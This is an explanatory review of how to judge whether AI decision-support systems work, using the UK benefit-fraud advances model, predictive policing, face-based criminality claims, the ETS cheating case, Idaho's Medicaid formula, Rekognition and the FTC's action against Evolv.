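# Validity of AI Decision-Support Systems

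## What it means for a decision-support system to work

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, a flag or a recommendation to a person who makes a decision about someone else. A judge sees a risk score before deciding whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. A nurse gets an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a school counsellor gets a list of pupils who seem likely to drop out. Most of these tools use a statistical model, fitted to records of past cases, to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. The models are often simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, found that most instruments in use there appear to rest on older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

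US courts use decision-support systems on more than a million defendants a year before trial, according to Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*. Organisations adopt these systems to bring order to complicated casework, make decisions less arbitrary and improve predictions. Researchers have taken two approaches to judging whether the systems achieve these aims. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, ask whether a deployed system does its job at all, which they call functionality. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, start from validity, the social science term for whether an instrument measures or predicts what it is said to.

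### From data to policy goal

A prediction affects people only through a chain of steps, which *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Data about a person go into a model, which produces a score. A cut-off turns the score into a category such as "high risk". A member of staff then makes a decision, and the decision affects an outcome, which the organisation cares about for the sake of some wider goal. Any step can fail even if all the earlier ones work.

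A British tool for detecting benefit fraud is a useful example. Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and new claimants can ask for a repayable advance to support them until their first regular payment. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, traces the tool to a 2020 finding by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The office found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first year and a half of online applications. The Department for Work and Pensions responded with new controls, and in 2021 it added a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent.

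Problems can start with the data. The Department for Work and Pensions wants to know whether a request is fraudulent. Fraud is the construct, the thing of interest that nobody can observe directly. The department's records show how its staff dealt with earlier requests. Its fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if an employee went on to refuse the payment. The refusal is the label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained or tested to predict, and it serves as a proxy for fraud. If the tool flags an honest claimant and staff wrongly refuse the payment, the case therefore counts as a fraud caught. If it flags a skilled fraudster who gets past the reviewer, the case counts as a false alarm. A model could predict refusals very well and fraud less well. Hospitals have the same problem with tools that predict a patient's future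 medical costs as a proxy for health need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that costs are what billing systems record.

A score can predict a sound label poorly, either for everyone or for some groups. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests at only 0.58 times the rate of the younger group's. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for the age groups with this pattern, and committed to retraining it.

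Even a good flag has to change what someone does. Here it sends a request to an employee, who decides whether to pay; the Department for Work and Pensions can pay unflagged requests automatically. According to the department's transparency record for the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee sees no score and does not know that a model picked the case, and the department mixes in control cases to guard against bias. In most settings where these tools are used, staff do see the score, and they may follow it too readily or stop paying attention to it. Raji and colleagues (2026) note that too many alerts can make staff less responsive, especially when they are short of time.

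Even when staff act correctly on a flag, the outcome depends on what their action achieves. A claimant whom the department refuses can ask for another advance, so a correct refusal may prevent a loss or only postpone it. A forecast of rain is enough to justify carrying an umbrella because everyone knows what umbrellas do, but the effect of an hour of extra advising on a struggling pupil is less certain. If Y(0) is how the pupil would fare without the advising and Y(1) is how the same pupil would fare with it, a dropout score estimates Y(0), while the benefit of the advising is Y(1) − Y(0). The pupils at greatest risk are not always the ones who would gain the most. A school may still want to put them first because they are the worst off. That is a choice about values, and a school that buys a risk score has made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

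The last link runs from outcomes to the policy goal, in this case protecting public money. According to figures that the department's most senior official gave to Parliament, and which Trendall reports, staff refused about 7,000 requests in three years after the model had flagged them, directly saving less than £5 million. Estimated losses on advances did fall a great deal over the life of the tool, to somewhere between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, and the department says that the model contributed. The same official wrote, however, that the wider improvements in controls had prevented a considerably larger amount of fraud. Asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost of building and running the model, the department did not say. So every earlier link could be in good order and the tool could still have cost more than it saved. (These figures predate an effectiveness assessment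 that the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July 2026.)

### Measuring the score

Developers mostly report on the early part of the chain, using a few standard measures that are easy to misread. In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and buys a tool that flags suspicious ones. The 2% is plausible, since a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) put benefit fraud at 2.2%, although that is a share of spending, not of claims.

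Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. This tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 160 of the 200 fraudulent claims. It also flags a tenth of the 9,800 legitimate claims, which adds another 980. Only 14% of the 1,140 flagged claims are therefore fraudulent. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is probably the most useful number for an official reviewing a flagged claim.

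Overall accuracy, the proportion of claims that the tool classifies correctly, is much less useful. Here it is 89.8%, from 160 correct flags and 8,820 correct non-flags. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate and catch no fraud. The Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* gives a similar example from criminal justice: if 1% of people will commit a violent crime, a model can be 99% accurate by predicting that nobody will.

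Rarity does most of the damage, and the arithmetic is short. Odds are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not. Pollanen works with the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (one minus specificity). By Bayes' theorem:

odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent = odds that any claim is fraudulent × likelihood ratio

For the invented tool, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.10, or 8. The starting odds of 2 to 98 therefore become 16 to 98 after a flag, the same 14%. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, a flag from the same tool would be correct about 47% of the time. For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of 49, which at the same sensitivity means a specificity above 98%. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of current pretrial tools at roughly 2 to 6, for violent re-arrest rates mostly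 between 2% and 5%. Even with a ratio of 6 and a rate of 5%, about three-quarters of the people flagged for violence would not be re-arrested for a violent offence.

The invented tool still has some value. An office that picked 1,140 claims at random would find about 23 frauds, and the tool finds seven times as many. The department's headline figure for its advances model, 2.9 times more effective than a control sample, is a similar ratio. Even with a ratio like that, a large majority of flagged claimants can have done nothing wrong. How much that matters depends on what a flag leads to. For advances that staff approved after a flag, the median delay was one day. Many people would accept a good many false alarms if a flag led only to a delay that short, but few would if it led to jail.

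Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also flags more honest claimants, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat the choice as a normative one. To compare models without choosing a cut-off, researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented tool's AUROC is 0.85 if we treat its flag as a two-level score and count ties as half. That is well above the 0.64 to 0.73 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite from a systematic review of six pretrial instruments. But the AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it stays at 0.85 whether 14% or 47% of the flags are right.

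A high AUROC also does not mean that the scores can be taken at face value, a confusion that *Forks Over Knives* (2020) identifies in work on criminal justice tools. That depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among claims that a well-calibrated model scores at 10%, about one in ten turns out to be fraudulent. Halving every score would ruin that model's calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Conversely, a model that gave every claim in the example a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between claims. Rescaling the scores can repair calibration, but as Pollanen shows, it cannot make the model any better at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones.

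### Three questions and a comparison

All of these measures test whether the score predicts what it is said to predict, but only if the label is a fair proxy for the construct, since each is calculated by treating the label as the truth. Whether the score changes decisions and whether outcomes improve compared with what would have been done without the tool are two further questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who divide the field a little differently, stress that answering one such question does not settle the others. A tool may predict well but no better than judges. It may outperform judges on its own but not improve their decisions when they receive it as advice, and an excellent recommendation will have very little effect if judges routinely disregard it.

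Radiology has had a formal version of this distinction since 1991, a hierarchy of evidence with six levels. The lowest two are technical feasibility and stand-alone diagnostic accuracy. The next four are, in order, the effects on the radiologist's diagnosis, on treatment, on the patient's health and on society's costs. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used this hierarchy to sort the published evidence on 173 AI products on sale in Europe. By March 2023, 66% had some peer-reviewed evidence, but only 31% had any above the level of accuracy. A review of 21 studies, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, included one randomised trial and no study that assessed patient outcomes. Accuracy is easier to study because it requires only old scans and a list of correct answers, whereas finding out whether patients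 fare better requires following them and comparing them with other patients.

The question about outcomes is so much harder because it needs this comparison. Each claim is decided, or each patient treated, either with the tool or without it, and researchers have to estimate what would have happened in the other case. They also have to define "without it". Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do if it had no model. It might rely on staff judgement or apply a simple rule about who qualifies. It might also spend the money on more staff or more places, which would make the choice of whom to help less pressing. Raji and colleagues cite recent work in which expanding access did more for social welfare than improving predictions.

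Whether a tool works can depend on which of these alternatives it is compared with. The example of the 10,000 claims shows this, assuming that a careful review always uncovers fraud. The tool is much better than random checks, finding one fraud for every seven reviews instead of one in fifty. We can't tell whether it is better than a simple rule, such as reviewing every claim with an unverified address, without testing the rule on the same claims. Compared with hiring enough staff to review everything, the tool misses 40 frauds but avoids 8,860 reviews, so the better choice depends on what a review costs and how much money a typical fraud takes.

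The real case has the same ambiguity. The department's figure of 2.9 compares the model with a control sample. But before the model was in use, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. A comparison with that process would have to weigh the appointments saved against any fraud the interviews would have stopped. In the transparency record's field for alternatives considered, the department wrote that its other fraud controls were complementary to the tool, not alternatives to it. That may be true of how the controls operate, but it does not show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

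An organisation should name the alternative it will compare the system with before it starts. Afterwards it will be tempted to choose the one that makes the system look best, and it may no longer be able to collect data on the alternative. The department has a new chance to name one in advance for its Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims that may be wrong. These reviews have saved an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to select claims for review, with staff still making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Because the reviews already save money without the model, the department should compare what reviewers find using the model with what the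 same reviewers would find if it went on choosing claims as it does now.

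## Case reports: how Raji and colleagues classified failures

When an organisation has not compared its system with an alternative, the first sign of trouble often comes from outside, in a news story, an audit or a lawsuit. Raji and colleagues based *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) on a collection of such cases. They open the paper by stating that "deployed AI systems often do not work", and they ask why so few of the people who study and regulate AI treat this as a problem.

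### The functionality assumption

Raji and colleagues argue that most debate about AI takes working products for granted, a habit they call the functionality assumption. They cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines in which few guidelines acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised, and only one explicitly asked that AI fulfil public expectations. These omissions are fairly weak evidence, since the guideline writers may have left performance to procurement rules or product law.

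Fairness research provides better evidence. Much of it looks for the best trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness to different groups, which presumes that the model would be good at something useful without fairness constraints. Audits of hiring software often check the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. These audits rarely report whether the software can pick good employees, and a program that picked applicants at random would generally satisfy the rule.

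Demands for explanation can also overlook whether a system works. Telling rejected applicants how to raise their scores helps them only if the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Raji and colleagues find exceptions, including US guidelines for medical software and the draft of the EU's AI Act, which both asked for evidence of performance.

Raji and colleagues also thought in 2022 that critics of AI were too ready to believe in its powers. They called the fear that humans might lose control of AI "extremely premature", and complained that people who worried about language models producing convincing misinformation overlooked how limited the models were. Language models are now far more capable. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that California already requires a handful of leading developers to report loss-of-control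 events, and that New York will follow in 2027. They also find that malfunctions still cause documented harm, so Raji and colleagues' advice to check whether a given product works still holds, even though their forecasts are dated.

### From 283 cases to ten kinds of failure

Raji and colleagues consider three simple definitions of functionality and reject them all. The first is that a product is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is that it meets the vendor's claims, but a vendor can choose a specification too modest to solve the buyer's problem. The third is that it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, but people also expect privacy and fairness, so this definition would take in most of AI ethics.

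Raji and colleagues classified the ways in which systems fail rather than proposing a fourth definition. They started from AIAAIC, a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalists and other contributors. They kept a case if the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and if its failure had caused the reported harm. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each case with the cause of the failure, met to merge and regroup the tags, and repeated the process until they had ten kinds of failure in four families. They then chose well-known cases from the press and the academic literature to illustrate each kind.

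| Family | Kind of failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | No plausible link connects the data to the thing predicted |
| | Practically impossible | The data that the task needs do not exist or are out of reach |
| Engineering failures | Design | Developers chose unsuitable inputs, targets or priorities |
| | Implementation | Developers carried out a reasonable plan badly |
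| | Missing safety features | Nothing catches errors that developers could have foreseen |
| Failures after deployment | Robustness | Real conditions differ from those in development |
| | Adversarial attack | Someone deliberately makes the system fail |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Users do something that the designers did not plan for |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | The seller's claims are untrue |
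| | Misrepresented capabilities | The seller markets the product for a purpose it cannot reliably serve |

### Reading criminality from faces

The paper's example of a conceptually impossible task is identifying criminals from photographs. In 2020 Harrisburg University announced software that it said could do this with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias", then withdrew the press release after an outcry. Earlier, in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) had trained four kinds of classifier on 1,856 photographs of Chinese men with and without convictions. The best classifier reached almost 90% accuracy, and Wu and Zhang concluded that their results established the method's validity.

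In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) explain what went wrong, starting with the label. They imagine five photographs of one person, taken at different times: before ever thinking of a crime, after planning one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. A developer has to label each photograph "criminal" or "non-criminal". Labelling the first one "criminal" assumes that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Starting the label at any later photograph assumes that a plan, an act or a conviction changes a person's face. The label also depends on local law, since using marijuana, for example, can be a crime in one US state and legal in the next.

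If the label makes no sense, the high accuracy needs another explanation, and Bowyer and colleagues found one in the photographs. Wu and Zhang had taken their non-criminal photographs from the internet and their criminal ones from police sources. A later study, which reported 97% accuracy, had used police mugshots for one group and five other image collections for the other. All the mugshots were printed pictures digitised with the same model of camera, while the other images were taken directly of live people, so a classifier could separate the groups by recognising the camera. The mugshots showed people the police had arrested, not convicted criminals. One of the later study's authors told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract it.

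Both the label and the test had therefore failed, and a higher accuracy figure would have repaired neither.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Raji and colleagues describe many of these tools as "arguably practically impossible". Crime is a reasonably clear concept, but the task requires accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and the researchers argue that such records will never exist. Police learn of some crimes only if victims report them, and find others only where they patrol. The label is again at fault, since reported crime is a proxy for crime. If officers patrol where the software predicts crime and record more offences there, the next forecast may point to the same places. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists this feedback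 loop among the risks of crime mapping.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) later measured how often one such product, Geolitica (formerly PredPol), was right. In 2018 the software gave the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, about 80 predictions a day, each for one type of crime in a square about 500 feet across during a shift of nearly 12 hours. The reporters compared 23,631 of these predictions with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 came true, a rate below half a percent. The reporters left out the 129 predictions that had coincided with a police visit, because a patrol might deter the predicted crime. Officials said that even those visits were coincidences and that the department had hardly used the software.

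The figure is accurate as a count, but it makes the software look worse than it was. The Markup's companion article on methods, *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), gives a total of 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months, or about one a day. With 80 predictions a day, even perfect foresight would have produced a hit rate of only about 1.4%, or slightly more where squares overlapped, so most of the failure rate came from the number of predictions. A better measure is the software's sensitivity, the share of crimes that fell inside a matching prediction, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this "slightly better" than throwing darts at a map, but its methods article gives no figure for randomly placed squares.

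An earlier study, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), compared an algorithm with human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In one Los Angeles division, the algorithm and the analyst each chose 20 squares per shift, and the researchers scored each set on days when officers had not received that map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's and 1.0% for random squares. In the two Kent divisions tested, the algorithm's squares contained 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst's.

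The researchers also tested the effect on crime by randomly choosing each day whether officers in three Los Angeles divisions would get the algorithm's map or the analyst's. They estimated that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analyst's maps had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. Some of the researchers were among the company's founders, which is a reason to want an independent replication. *Was the pope to blame?*, a paper on a later policing experiment, quotes the US National Academies as finding too few rigorous studies for firm conclusions about whether crime prediction software works.

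These results are evidence that forecasting reported burglaries is not "practically impossible", because reported crime clusters in a small number of places and an algorithm can learn where. The results do not answer the objection about the label. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims underreport these crimes and reply that this affects the algorithm and the analyst equally. That makes the comparison between the two reasonably fair, but the records are still not enough to tell whether either found the places with the most crime. The practical gain was also small, since more than 95% of the crimes in the Los Angeles test happened outside the algorithm's squares.

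Forecasts about people can fail in a different way, when nobody has settled how to act on them. In 2013 Chicago's police began a pilot with a list of people whom a model rated as likely to be involved in shootings. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot, found that being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of becoming a victim of a shooting or homicide. It did make the person more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because some officers used the list to find suspects. The evaluators found it unclear how officers were meant to use the predictions.

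### Engineering failures

Raji and colleagues' example of a design failure has since become harder to classify. In 2014 the BBC showed that staff at English test centres in the UK were helping visa applicants cheat, partly by letting fluent speakers take the speaking test for them. Educational Testing Service, the American non-profit behind the test, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice under different names. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 88% of tests. Two human listeners then checked each recording and confirmed 58% of the cases. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with "invalid" results.

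It did this for two years before asking an independent expert how reliable the evidence was. Educational Testing Service had run no pilot for this test and used no control group, so nobody had measured how often the process accused an honest candidate. An expert for the National Union of Students thought the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert put wrongful accusations at well below 1%, partly by using an error rate from a pilot with a similar test. There were 33,663 invalid UK results, so about 340 would be wrong at an error rate of 1% and about 10,000 at 30%.

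Raji and colleagues think the system's designers put far more effort into finding cheats than into protecting honest candidates, although they admit that they do not know how the developers tuned the software. They add that only 3,600 of about 12,500 appeals succeeded. That figure is weak evidence for or against the software's accuracy, because most people had to appeal on human rights grounds and the Home Office did not track why they won. It did study the first 385 appeals it lost, and found that 17% of the winners had proved their innocence and that cheating remained unproven in another 57% of cases.

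The courts have since sided with the Home Office. In March 2022 the Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) found the evidence "amply sufficient" to require an answer from anyone whose result it linked to a stand-in, and the process "not shown to have been generally inaccurate". The Home Office's current guidance for caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), still relies on that ruling and a 2024 ruling that reaffirmed it. The rulings apply the civil standard of proof, under which cheating has to be more likely than not. Where cheating is very common, even a mediocre detector can meet that standard. If half of all candidates cheated, a detector with a likelihood ratio of 8, like the invented fraud tool, would be right in eight of every nine accusations. The clearest failure was therefore that the Home Office acted on the flags before anyone had measured their error rate, and the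 case is much weaker evidence that the software did not work.

Idaho's formula for disability support is a simpler example. In 2011 the state set out to build an algorithm to limit how much assistance people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could get from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some recipients suddenly faced drastic cuts. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated them, officials called the formula a trade secret, and a class action forced its disclosure. The developers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and nonsensical figures, then built the formula on the rest. Raji and colleagues class this as an implementation failure, in this case a failure to check the data properly, since using past records might have worked if the records had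 been sound.

An appeal might have caught the resulting errors, but Idaho's appeal reviewers felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results. The paper classifies the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, in the same category as a smoke alarm that a wave of the hand could switch off by accident. This failure comes at the end of the process and matters even when the model is good, because good models still make some mistakes.

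### Failures in use and in sales

A system can also pass its tests but fail in use. Raji and colleagues illustrate poor robustness with a Google search feature that used a language model. When asked what to do if someone has a seizure, the feature answered with a list of things not to do, because the model had missed the negation in its source. For adversarial attacks, they cite face-detection systems that people can fool with 3D-printed masks. These systems process the input as designed, but someone has falsified it. Raji and colleagues caution that much research on such attacks pays little attention to what real adversaries are likely to do.

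The example of an unanticipated interaction comes from Las Vegas, where police used facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, the probe image, with a database of known faces. The quality of the probe image strongly affects whether the system can find the right person. In one year, almost half of the department's searches used images that its own records described as "non-suitable". An accuracy figure measured on good photographs is of little use for such searches. The failure came from the images staff entered, but the designers could have made the system warn about poor images or reject them.

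The last two kinds of failure occur before the buyer starts using the product. ScaleFactor, a start-up, told small businesses that its AI could do their bookkeeping. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors. In that case, the claimed functionality was largely fictitious. Misrepresentation is subtler. For example, Amazon marketed its face-matching service to police with a lower confidence threshold than it later said they should use.

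### What a collection of failures can show

These cases come from very different products, and several, such as the search feature and the bookkeeping service, are not decision-support systems. The larger problem with using them to show that AI "often" fails is that they don't come with a count of all the systems in use. Raji and colleagues selected all 283 cases because they were failures. The other cases in the repository were also incidents or controversies, so 283 out of 800 is not a failure rate. Systems that work as expected are rarely reported to journalists.

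Mengesha and colleagues separate the quantities that a raw count of incidents mixes together. Roughly:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents that get reported

If reports double, any of the three may have doubled. To estimate the middle term, an analyst needs a question with a defined population, exposure, harm and period. For the benefit tool in the previous section, one such question would be, "How many honest claimants do staff refuse each year after the model flags them?" An analyst cannot answer that from any collection of news stories, or from the department's own records if every refusal is recorded as a fraud.

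Some incidents are also more likely to be reported than others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in the repository that Raji and colleagues used came from the United States, 6.5% from the UK and 5.9% from China. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a similar bias in the AI Incident Database, which relies almost entirely on English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, notes that such databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Mengesha and colleagues add that news coverage favours sudden and dramatic harm. This probably leaves out many failures of decision-support systems, since a claimant who waits longer or gets a smaller allowance may never learn that a model was involved. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the collection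 suggests.

However, a few failures are enough to refute the assumption that deployed systems can be trusted to work. Case reports can also show where a system broke down. Without the Idaho lawsuit, a statistician could have found that the formula's allowances were poor but might never have learned about the discarded records.

The ten categories work better as a checklist than as a basis for counting failures, because a case can fit more than one category. Idaho's formula appears in two. The English test case could fit under design, implementation or missing safety features, depending on whether one blames the software, the lack of a pilot or the obstacles to appeal. Raji and colleagues do not report how many of the 283 cases fell into each category or whether other people would sort them the same way, and agreement might well be low. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident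 Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents and two other classification schemes, concluded that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable.

"Impossible" covers both conceptual and practical obstacles. Reading criminality from faces is conceptually impossible because the photographs have no correct labels, so collecting more would not help. Predictive policing faces a practical obstacle, a lack of good data, and data can improve. A city could survey residents about unreported crimes and check the forecasts against the answers, at least for some offences and areas. Raji and colleagues accept that a task may be practically impossible for one developer and feasible for another, and that arguments for conceptual impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds.

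A less demanding standard may therefore be more useful to a regulator. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of how the United States could regulate "impossible AI", describes a proposal by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues to treat all systems that make decisions by predicting people's futures as "presumptively illegitimate". Developers would have to show that their system overcomes the usual flaws, so opponents would no longer need to prove that success is impossible.

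### Does a broken product need weighing?

Raji and colleagues conclude from their cases that a product must work before we can weigh its benefits and drawbacks, and that one that doesn't work has no place on the market. In their view, this also makes the law easier to apply, because consumer protection and product liability law already deal with faulty goods.

The argument holds for software that reads criminality from faces. Its output carries no information about the thing it claims to predict, so there is no benefit to set against the harm of a false accusation. Most decision-support systems are not like that. They carry some information, and whether it is enough depends on what people do with it. Suppose that acting on a correct flag brings a benefit B and acting on a false one does harm C. Acting on the flags does more good than harm if:

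B / C > false flags / correct flags

The invented fraud tool had 980 false flags and 160 correct ones, so it is worth acting on if the benefit of catching one fraud outweighs the harm of about six false alarms. That depends on what a flag leads to, so the same tool could "work" in one office and not in another. For robberies and serious assaults in Plainfield, 32 of 5,722 predictions were correct, or about 178 false predictions for each correct one. If officers had spent 20 minutes at every predicted square, roughly the average length of the recorded visits, the department would have used about 60 hours of patrol time for each correct prediction. Even then, a 20-minute visit could easily have missed a robbery at another time in the shift.

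So for these systems, deciding that a product does not work already involves weighing its harms and benefits. Raji and colleagues reject all three definitions of functionality, which leaves them without a threshold that would avoid this. They partly concede this when they write that expectations of a product depend on who holds them. Their argument is stronger as a rule that a seller should show what a system can do before anyone asks the public to accept its risks.

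Even a product that does nothing uses money that could be spent on something else. Plainfield's contract set a first-year fee of $20,500. A police captain there doubted that the department had used the software much "if at all", and told The Markup that the money could have gone to the department's summer mentoring programme for children.

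## Investigations and enforcement: testing what sellers claim

Outsiders can sometimes test a product by buying access to it. In 2018 the Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition this way, a face-matching service that Amazon was selling to police departments. It compared photographs of the 535 members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and the software matched 28 members, all of them falsely. Raji and colleagues note that a disproportionate share of the 28 were people of colour.

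Amazon objected to the ACLU's settings. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score, and the customer chooses how high the score must be for a match to count. The ACLU had left this threshold at its default, while Amazon said police should set it at 95% or 99%, which would have produced fewer false matches. But Raji and colleagues cite evidence that Amazon's own blog posts and sales campaigns had used thresholds of 80% or 85%, and that the advice to set them higher was buried in manuals that users did not read. At least one police customer said it had not known it needed to change the default.

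The ACLU's test therefore fairly represented what a police department would get if it bought the service and switched it on. The test could not establish how many departments did so, or how many innocent people they investigated as a result. Only Amazon and its customers had records that might show either number.

Auditors, regulators and courts can often demand such records, which is their main advantage over outside researchers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a paper mostly about self-driving cars, point out that a system's developer or operator often knows the most about how much people use it and how it fails. That organisation may also have an interest in the evaluation's conclusions. An investigator with legal powers can compare a company's written claim with a measured result and find out what the company knew when it made the claim.

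### The legal argument

Raji and colleagues argue that the law already deals with faulty products, whereas discrimination and due process raise hard questions about how existing law applies to AI. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find", they write. They focus on US law, where they see five main routes for dealing with faulty AI.

| Route | What someone must show | Main difficulty |
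|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A material claim about the product is misleading, whether or not the seller meant to deceive | A seller can avoid making specific claims |
| Unfair practice | The practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh | Someone has to weigh the benefits |
| Product liability | A defect in the product injured someone, who need not be the buyer | Courts may not treat software as a product |
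| Warranty | The product is unfit for its ordinary purpose, or for a purpose the seller knew the buyer had in mind | Compensation is roughly limited to the value of the sale |
| Fraud | The seller knowingly misrepresented the product and the victim relied on it | Knowledge is hard to prove |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive and unfair practices. The legal test for unfairness includes weighing a product's pros and cons, which Raji and colleagues consider unnecessary when the product is broken. Deception fits their argument better because the seller's own claim provides the standard that they could not find in any general definition of functionality. The regulator only has to show that the product falls short of the claim or that the seller had no good evidence for it.

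Product liability was the least tested route. Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. Courts doubted whether software counted as a product and tended to treat the losses it caused as purely economic, a matter for contract law. It is also hard to say how much testing is enough, because nobody can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs. Raji and colleagues reply that their cases involve much more basic failures than an obscure bug, and that courts increasingly accept a product's failure to do its obvious job as circumstantial evidence of a defect. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product.

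### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners, called Express, that alert a guard when someone may be carrying a weapon. It advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deception. According to the complaint, more than 800 schools had Express scanners, and at several schools the scanners had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner at a school in Utica, New York, missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student.

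School officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. If that means half the students without weapons set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 unarmed students every morning. The scanner might still detect weapons, but the school would lose most of the speed and savings it had paid for. Ordinary metal detectors are the obvious alternative, and several of the disputed claims compared Express with them.

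The investigation also uncovered problems with a test report that Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that the company had helped design the experiment and had worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report. Researchers relying on Evolv's marketing and the published report could not have known about this or corrected for it.

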